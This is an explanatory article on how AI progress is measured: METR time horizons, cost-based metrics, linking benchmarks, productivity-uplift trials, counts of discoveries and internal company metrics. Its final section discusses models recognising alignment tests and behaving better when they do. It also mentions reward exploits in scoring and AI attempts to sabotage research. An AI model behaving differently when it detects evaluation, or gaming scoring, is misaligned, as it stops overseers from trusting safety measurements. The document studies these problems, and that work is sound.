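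### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a scale that can outlast any single test: the time a human expert needs for a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the model works, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes such tasks much faster than a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

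1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools that the models get. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long.
2. Where there are no usable timings, an expert's estimate takes their place. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put this at 29% of tasks.
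3. Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers then look for attempts that succeeded by exploiting the scoring.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β shows how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives

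80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 80% horizon is 3 hours when the slope of its success curve, β, is 1, but only 45 minutes when β is 0.5. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than an hour.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and the chance on each task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Users who need near-certain success would prefer a 99% horizon, but one of the method's main developers, writing for METR, estimated that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon could come out as zero.

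Estimates of how long tasks take humans are rough. METR estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move horizons 2.3-fold in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor cancels out when comparing an old model with a new one, but an error that affects only the longest tasks does not, and most of those tasks have no human timings.

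The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why the upper limit widens first

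In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, though it had human timings for only five of those 31. The extra tasks narrowed the uncertainty, lowering the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. They also lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

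The new room didn't last. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". To see what saturation does to the estimate, suppose the longest tasks in a suite take people 8 hours, there are ten of them, and β is 0.6. Rearranging the curve gives h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β), so the horizon implied by these ten tasks is:

| Solved out of ten | Implied 50% horizon |
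|---|---|
| 4 | 4 hours |
| 5 | 8 hours |
| 6 | 16 hours |
| 7 | 33 hours |
| 8 | 81 hours |
| 9 | 312 hours |
| 10 | no upper limit |

For a model that solves seven, two fewer successes would divide its estimated horizon by four, while two more would multiply it by more than nine. The model's results on shorter tasks also help rule out a very low horizon. To rule out a very high one, the suite would need longer tasks that the model fails, and it has few or none.

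METR's intervals widened in this way:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The first three rows are METR's January figures, from before it corrected a modelling mistake that had modestly raised recent readings. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take over eight hours, each at least once.

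Near a test's ceiling, small analytical choices matter a lot. METR reported in March that leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Counting the model as successful on every task under 15 minutes lowers its horizon to 9 hours, even though this improves its results. The model's few real failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% success at a longer task length. The test has no tasks over 30 hours, so there are hardly any data on long tasks to offset this effect.

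When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Such a measurement still shows that a model's time horizon is long, but it can't support a comparison between two models above the limit.

In November 2026, METR published results from a newer suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The newer suite again leaves some room to measure further improvement. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to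 measure.

Time horizons are also harder to interpret for longer tasks, because a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs, while debugging a failing program has to be done by one person as a single task. Cotra suspects that the measure starts to lose its meaning at several weeks of work, since agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing them up. A colleague of hers proposed instead measuring the calendar time that a large human team would need, which would count only the part of a project that can't be split.

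### Measures that include spending

A time horizon also depends on how much computing the model may use. METR's 2026 survey of alternative metrics starts from two curves, one for a model and one for people, that show the score reached at each level of spending. The invented scores below are for speeding up a computer program, and they have no upper limit. Each tenfold rise in spending adds 25 points for people and for models B and C, but only 10 for model A.

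| Spending | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 75 |
| $100 | 25 | 40 | 75 | 100 |
| $1,000 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 125 |
| $10,000 | 75 | 60 | 125 | 150 |

Two of the measures don't use a human baseline: score at fixed spending, which compares models' results on the same budget, and spending at fixed score, which compares what each model costs to reach the same result. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as a person given the same money. Human-relative cost is what a person costs divided by what the model costs for the same score.

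| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $1,000 | 50 | 100 | 125 |
| Spending to score 50 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| Expenditure horizon | $1,000 | none | none |
| Human-relative cost at score 50 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

Model A follows the usual pattern of recent years, beating people on small budgets and losing to them on large ones. B and C beat people at every budget, so there is no largest budget at which they match people, and the expenditure horizon can't distinguish them. The maximum saving from using a model instead of a person is about $330 for A but undefined for B, which saves 99 times whatever the user spends. Human-relative cost still works, and by that measure C is ten times cheaper than B.

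The measures that remain useful also have weaknesses. If scores were capped at 100, B and C would tie at a budget of $1,000. Testers can separate them again by lowering the budget, and METR quotes the UK AI Security Institute as saying that, without a cap on tokens, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons. But with a tight budget, the test measures what a model can do cheaply. Spending at a fixed score, by contrast, tracks the price of an old achievement and can't be measured for a model that can't reach that score.

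Human-relative cost varies with the chosen score unless the two curves have the same shape. For model A it is 4 at a score of 40 and 0.25 at a score of 60, so a single published ratio could make A look either cheaper or more expensive than a person. The ratio also changes when wages change, which is a reason to record human hours as well as dollars. It can be measured only at scores a person has reached, and matching C's 125 points would require paying a person $1 million.

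### Linking an old test to a new one

Testers can also keep a series going by putting old and new tests on one scale. They need something in common between them, either questions that appear in both or models that have taken both. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the same approach to build an index from several mathematics tests, with the formula

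chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 for every question and all the questions on the old test have a difficulty of 0, a model P that scores 88% on that test has an ability of 2. P then scores 27% on the new test, so the new questions have a difficulty of 3, one unit above P's ability. A later model, Q, takes only the new test and scores 73%, so its ability is 4. On the old test Q would have scored 98%, only ten points more than P despite its much higher ability.

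The estimate of Q's ability depends on P's scores. If P had seen some of the old questions in training and would otherwise have scored 73%, its true ability was 1. The new test's difficulty is then 2 and Q's ability is 3, so contamination of the old test raised the estimate for Q, which never took it. A larger computing budget can cause the opposite error. If testers allow ten times more computing on the new test and P scores 50% instead of 27%, the new questions appear to have a difficulty of 2. If Q scores 73% with the same larger budget, the estimate of its ability is then too low.

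The formula also gives each question the same difficulty for every model, so the scale fails if different questions are hard for different models. This could happen, since METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because of poor perception. Suppose the old test covers programming and the new one relies on reading screens. P does badly on the new test because its vision is poor, so the test seems very difficult. A later model with better vision but no better programming then gets a high ability score. Testers can check for this by repeating the link with several models. If the new test's estimated difficulty changes a lot depending on which models they use, one scale can't describe both tests.

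Even with a sound link between tests, it's uncertain how much improvement each step on the scale represents. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* accepts that a higher benchmark score usually indicates a better model, but argues that it doesn't show how much better. Epoch AI's index gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, but another 20 points would be an equal advance only according to the index's own formula. The time horizon is easier to interpret because people who have never seen the test understand what an hour of work is. Epoch AI's index can use many more tests, including those that nobody has timed people on.

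### Clean tasks and real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that results on tidy tasks badly overstate what AI does at work. Its estimated METR horizons at 80% success are 33 times longer than the figure from data on AI use inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one for Google. These multiples are uncertain because METR hadn't measured the horizons, so Naam inferred them from Epoch Capabilities Index scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides more direct evidence by trying six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

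METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, with complete instructions and success criteria that a program can check. An eight-hour task is one that would take a new hire or outside contractor eight hours, not someone who already knows the project. In METR's studies, models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring covered the work as a whole instead of automatic checks alone. As a METR researcher wrote, the problem is hard to fix because developers can train their models on anything a program can grade.

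The newer suite partly addresses the objection. It includes tasks that need judgment, such as designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at these than at coding.

METR's main defence is that the rate of growth matters more than the level, and it has found similar exponential trends in other fields. But Naam reports that the gap between test results and real work grew between June and October 2026, which would rule out correcting the trend with a fixed delay. If the gap had stayed at a factor of 33 and horizons doubled every 131 days, real work would be about five doublings, or 22 months, behind. Epoch AI also cautions that the recent acceleration it found was in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and might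 not extend to other work. METR's trend is therefore good evidence about software tasks with checkable results, but applying it to a whole occupation requires separate evidence from that occupation.

### Timing people while they still work without AI

Both the time horizon and human-relative cost need a human baseline, a record of how people perform on the same task without AI. That record becomes difficult to create if people routinely use AI, and researchers running productivity trials have already struggled to get volunteers to work without it. Those who agree may be unusual or out of practice. Suppose a task takes an engineer 40 hours without AI today, but would take 60 hours for an engineer who had relied on AI for five years. If timings for all tasks rose in the same proportion, using the later ones would raise every model's measured horizon by half, even if the models hadn't changed.

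Testers can rerun an old model years later if someone has kept a copy, but they can't go back and measure how long a task took workers in 2026. Human baselines for long tasks are also slow and expensive to collect. Timing four attempts at each of 30 tasks that last 40 hours would take 4,800 hours of work and cost $480,000 at $100 an hour. Expert estimates cost far less, which helps explain why METR had timed people on so few of its longest tasks.

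A baseline is more useful later if it includes more than an average time. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, but couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time. Testers should therefore record failed attempts, each participant's experience and the tools they could use. They should also record scores at several points during each attempt, since finishing times alone aren't enough to plot the human spending curve. Timing new people on a few of the old tasks each year would show how far unaided performance had drifted.

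## Measuring how far AI speeds up research

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's or team's productivity. It matters especially in AI research, because researchers who work faster may produce better models sooner, and those models may speed up the next round of research. The evidence comes from experiments, surveys, counts of discoveries, and AI companies' internal records.

### Why the productivity trial became unreliable

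METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

That result applied to the tools of early 2025, so METR began another study in August with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the following February that AI now seemed to reduce the original group's times by 18% (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and the new group's by 4% (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Neither result is clearly different from zero.

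METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving out a few tasks that AI speeds up greatly can change a trial's result a lot. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9 hours with it, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI reduces the total from 110 hours to 83, about 25%. If the programmer keeps the last task out of the trial, the measured reduction is only 10%.

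METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people decline. Recorded times became hard to interpret when people ran several agents at once. A programmer who finishes two tasks in four hours by supervising two agents may log four hours for each. If each task would have taken four hours by hand, the records show no gain, although output has doubled.

METR thinks the trial probably understates the speed-up, but can't say by how much. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. METR could also have each person work entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would reduce selective submission, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up.

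Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they rely on people's estimates of how they would have worked without it. METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be quite unreliable. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that people may overrate a new tool, then take it for granted once they are used to it. They may also forget to report the gain on a task AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

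### Three correct answers to one question

Even an accurate answer to "how much faster are you with AI?" is ambiguous, because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks quicker. METR distinguishes three quantities:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time that a typical day's tasks from before AI would take without AI, divided by the time they would take with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks people choose now that they have AI.
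- Uplift in value is the value of what people produce with AI, divided by the value of what they produced before.

Under some simplifying assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing pull requests (proposed code changes). Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time needed for a pull request but doesn't change the time needed for a document.

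| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | +33% |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | +50% |

If the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from 4 to 5.66, or by 41%.

The range widens when AI has a larger effect. Suppose a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one. The engineer used to produce 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day, and now produces 4 of each. Someone could truthfully report an uplift of 67% on the old tasks (which took 8 hours and would now take 4.8), 124% in value, or 200% on the new tasks (which take 8 hours and would have taken 24).

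Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, derive the inequality from the theory of price indices, with hours in place of prices. The reasoning is short if doing twice as much of everything doubles the value of a day's work. If the uplift on old tasks is L, a person with AI can do L times as many of each old task in a day, for L times the value. People would change their mix of tasks only to do better than that, so the uplift in value is at least L. If the uplift on new tasks is P, a person without AI could do only 1/P as much of each of today's tasks in a day, for 1/P of today's value. People could have chosen that mix before AI but preferred another, so their old work was worth at least as much, and the uplift in value is at most P.

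The proof assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task. Suppose the engineer in the first example wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents, and switches to 6 documents and 4 pull requests. These take 8 hours with AI and would take 10 without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 25%, less than the 33% on old tasks.

The gap between time saved and value is largest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. With earlier tools, this had not been worth the effort. Suppose an app would have taken 200 hours by hand or 20 with the earlier tools, and now takes one. The uplift is 200-fold, but the owner had chosen not to spend 20 hours on the app, so it was worth less than 20 hours of their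 time.

Estimates based on chatbot records have a similar problem. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory estimated that Claude raises productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for tasks making up 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks about five times faster. But the fivefold figure comes from requests that people chose to give Claude. A translator might get that speed-up on a few paragraphs and none on the rest of the day's translation, so METR thinks 17% is probably too high.

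Estimating a productivity gain from the amount of code written also requires a model of how people divide their time. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the figure still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

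In a simple model, the gain from faster coding depends on how much of their time researchers spend on code and how much of the new code is useful. The model assumes that researchers always spend a share s of their time on code, and that the value of their work is code^s × other work^(1−s). Eight times as much code then raises value by a factor of 8^s, which is 2 if code takes a third of their time but only 1.5 if it takes a fifth. If half of the new code is padding, the factor of 2 falls to 1.6.

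### Vulnerabilities: recorded and exploited

Counts of discoveries avoid the question of what people would have done without AI. In August 2026 METR compared public records from several fields to see whether discovery had sped up since January. The clearest acceleration was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use:

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Linked to AI |
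|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

The last column probably understates AI's role, because people who report flaws don't have to say how they found them. Microsoft's records link only 1% of flaws to AI, yet the company told customers to expect more security fixes as AI helped defenders find more flaws.

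Vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited increased much less than recorded vulnerabilities overall. The security firm VulnCheck, which METR quotes, counted 10% more exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while all recorded vulnerabilities rose by 45%. The ratio of exploited to recorded vulnerabilities therefore fell by about a quarter.

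The number of recorded software flaws reflects how much people search for them and how well. It can rise while software gets safer, if developers fix the flaws before attackers use them. It also depends on funding. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $100 million of free AI use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The number of exploited flaws is closer to a measure of actual harm, but it lags because attackers may use a flaw months or years after its disclosure. The figures for early 2026 are therefore good evidence that AI has sped up the discovery of flaws, but weak evidence about how much it will eventually help attackers.

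### Mathematics: papers and solved problems

Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers on the main preprint server in July 2026, compared with 377 in January and an average of 368 a month in 2025. METR did not treat this increase as a doubling of discovery, because papers vary greatly in importance and AI makes them easier to write.

Solutions to problems from an existing list are better evidence, because nobody can add easy ones afterwards. The mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems had 13 dated solutions between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. In the next eight months or so, mathematicians and AI systems solved two more problems and half of another. Counting the partial solution, that makes three results, and at the old rate there would be about a 13% chance of three or more in eight months. AI contributed to two of the three, which is stronger evidence of its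 ability than the change in the rate.

Larger lists give more data, but the data are harder to interpret. Paul Erdős left many hundreds of problems, and AI has solved a large number of them in 2026. But METR could date most solutions only by the year of the paper that the list cites, and the rate of solutions had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR couldn't explain. The most famous lists are too short to show a trend, and they overlap. In August six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were still open. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, and because that problem is on the Millennium list, Hilbert's list of 1900 and Stephen Smale's list of 1998, counting the lists separately would record one proof as three breakthroughs.

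### Algorithms: how a flat line can mislead

METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running measures of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate, and its contributors credited a language model in only one change. AI set a record in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, cutting the time by about 23%, but people had made equally large improvements before.

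One of the seven was the matrix-multiplication exponent, ω. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps, and mathematicians have spent decades proving tighter upper limits on ω. The best limit fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024, to 2.3713 in 2024. All were human proofs, and METR saw no sign of acceleration.

According to Maier's November 2026 article on the result, OpenAI published a method in October that lowered the upper limit on the exponent from 2.3713 to 2.25. That drop is about 50 times the combined drop from the previous six improvements, and outside researchers have since proved the new limit again. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, which settled the exponent at exactly 2.25.

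METR had described the August data correctly, but a short period without an improvement is weak evidence when improvements are so rare. There were six in 14 years, or 0.43 a year. If AI had quadrupled that rate in January 2026, there would still have been a 37% chance of seeing no improvement by August. The series also records only finished proofs that beat the record, so it can't show that someone is close to one. AI had already found better methods for matrices of particular sizes, but these don't affect the exponent.

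The exponent is now useless as an indicator of progress, because it will stay at 2.25 however much AI improves. A safer indicator is how many of a large set of such problems change in a given period. The problems should differ in difficulty and be chosen before anyone knows which ones AI can solve.

The differences between fields may reflect how much people spent on using AI in each, how well suited AI is to the work, or how much is kept secret. Software companies have to tell customers about security fixes, while AI developers have good commercial reasons to hide a better training method. METR considers it quite plausible that AI developers are discovering such methods faster than the public record shows.

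### What AI companies could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that would show more of what happens inside AI companies. Many of them bear on more than one question, but they can be grouped by their main use:

| Question | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Could AI do the research? | Scores on research tasks; trials comparing people, AI, and people working with AI |
| How much of it does AI do? | Staff reports of AI use and speed-up; AI's role in high-stakes decisions; researchers' time use; research headcount; compute allocation; capital share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |
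| How fast is AI improving? | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given performance |
| Can people still oversee the work? | Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; misalignment tests; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI to subvert research |

Companies already hold most of the data on how much of the research AI does, but several of these metrics are hard to interpret.

*Research headcount* should eventually fall if AI replaces researchers. Before then it may rise, because AI that does half of a researcher's work can make the other half more valuable, which gives companies a reason to hire. Funding and competition for staff also affect headcount, so a growing research team isn't evidence against automation.

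*Time use* data would come from software that classifies what researchers do on their computers. Chan and colleagues would see strong evidence of automation if researchers shifted much of their time from writing code and running experiments to directing AI and checking its output. But more checking could mean either that AI is doing more or that its work has become less reliable. Recording defects would help distinguish between the two. The software also can't record thinking that researchers do away from their computers.

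*Compute allocation* is how a company divides its computing among training, experiments, its own AI agents and its customers. If internal agents' use grows faster than customers' use, the company is probably automating rather than just growing. But if agents do three times as much work with a model that needs a third of the computing per task, their share doesn't change.

Totals can hide large changes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that when the company restricted experiments with its Astra model because of security concerns, computing for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of that computing to other models, so the total for the workloads that OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

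*Capital share* here means spending on computing as a percentage of all research spending:

capital share = research computing costs / total research spending

Suppose a company spends $600 million on research computing and $400 million on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 60%. Another training run costing $1 billion raises the share to 80%, even if people still do the same work. If the price of computing then halves, the share falls to 67%. The share would be much more informative if it separated the computing that agents use from the computing used for training runs.

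### More agent work, and bottlenecks that move

OpenAI reported in September that, by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

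In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put researchers' median AI use at $2,400 a day. Agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for work on the code that runs finished models, and that some researchers used as much as $23,000 of AI a day.

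None of these numbers directly measures research progress. Agent-hours include failed and duplicated work, and they can fall when AI improves, for example when a new model does in one hour what used to take an agent four. Spending rises with use, but price cuts can hide the increase.

The completion rate is a better measure of ability, but it depends on which tasks researchers hand over. Suppose half of the tasks are monitoring and half are code for running models, with the success rates that OpenAI reported. Agents then complete 52% of the tasks. If monitoring grows to three quarters of the tasks, they complete 66%, even though they are no better at either type. Reporting each type separately, as OpenAI did for some tasks, avoids mistaking a change in the mix for a change in ability. Counting only unaided successes also matters, because in the September data, people stepped in at least once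 in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Research can also speed up much less than the tasks that AI takes over. If a share s of a project's time goes to work that AI makes k times faster, and the rest is unchanged, then

project speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

A ten-week project might involve four weeks of coding, three weeks of waiting for experiments and three weeks of deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks and is 1.6 times faster. Coding then takes up only 6% of the time, so making it ten times faster again saves less than half a week. Faster coding may also lead researchers to try to run more experiments on the same chips. If this raises the wait from three weeks to four and a half, the project takes 7.9 weeks, and the speed-up falls to 1.3 times.

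METR quotes a smaller-scale example reported by Google DeepMind. DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve made one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but this shortened the training time by only 1%. The formula implies that the operation took about 5% of the original training time.

OpenAI makes the same point about its own data. Its researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power. It expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the work that is hardest to automate. High-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' work. Some bottlenecks have eased, however. Researchers asked colleagues for less technical help, and one team stopped holding help sessions.

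Bottlenecks can also hide how close a large acceleration is. Chan and colleagues note that AI might do almost everything in a research project while people still choose its direction. Automating that last step would barely change the share of work AI does, but it could greatly speed up progress. Suppose AI has cut seven weeks of the ten-week project to half a week, but the three weeks of human judgment remain. Cutting those three weeks to half a week as well would make the project 3.5 times faster.

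### Measuring progress itself

It is therefore better to measure how fast the models improve. METR tried to do this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to Anthropic's internal data. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

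On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that Anthropic might have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did.

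*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models, which required internal access, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors. The index also covers mainly well-specified tasks, and "twice as fast" means only gaining twice as many index points a year.

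A faster pace of research doesn't show that AI caused the speedup. If a company doubles its staff and computing, its models may improve faster without help from AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

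The baseline period also matters. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at two years' worth of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. METR's comparison starts in March 2024, so a ratio of 1.9 doesn't by itself show whether Anthropic has reached that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the company already has.

Agent-hours, spending, lines of code, papers and recorded vulnerabilities mainly measure activity. To show faster progress, a measure needs a fixed result and a record of what it took to reach it. The computing needed to reach a given score meets this requirement if the test isn't saturated. So do solutions to a fixed list of problems and the calendar time from a research idea to a tested improvement in a company's main model. Headcount, time use, compute allocation and capital share are still useful alongside these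 measures because they help show whether AI, more people or more computing caused a change.

Public evidence of this kind is less dramatic than Anthropic's. In the nanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. METR counted five contributions by AI up to August. These accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement, and METR couldn't tell whether progress had accelerated. Companies may be making faster progress in private, or AI may be helping with work the contest doesn't include, such as building tasks for models to practise on.

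A company could test this by using its latest methods each quarter to train a small model to the same score, then publishing how much computing it needed. It would have to repeat the test at several sizes, because some improvements matter much more at large scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more computing.

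## Reading signals of AI risk when models can recognise tests

A model may be able to pass an alignment evaluation just by noticing that it is being tested, whereas it can't pass a hard mathematics exam that way. Alignment evaluations check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, usually by placing it in a simulated situation where misbehaviour would help it finish a task and counting how often it misbehaves. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, can change that count by behaving differently when it recognises one.

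When the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from one model to the next, the newer model may be safer, or it may have recognised the test more often and behaved well for that reason. The test may also miss misbehaviour that the newer model shows only in situations the designers didn't think to include.

### How awareness changes a measured rate

Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests, misbehaves at rate r₁ in those and at rate r₀ in the rest. Then

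measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 1% of the tests it recognises (r₁) and 10% of the tests it doesn't (r₀). If it recognises a fifth of its tests, the measured rate is 8.2%. If it learns to recognise four fifths of them, the measured rate drops to 2.8%, although its behaviour outside tests may not have changed.

OpenAI accepts that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and cites work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3. Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment fell to 0%, then rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. The suppression worked only partly, so 8% may still be too low.

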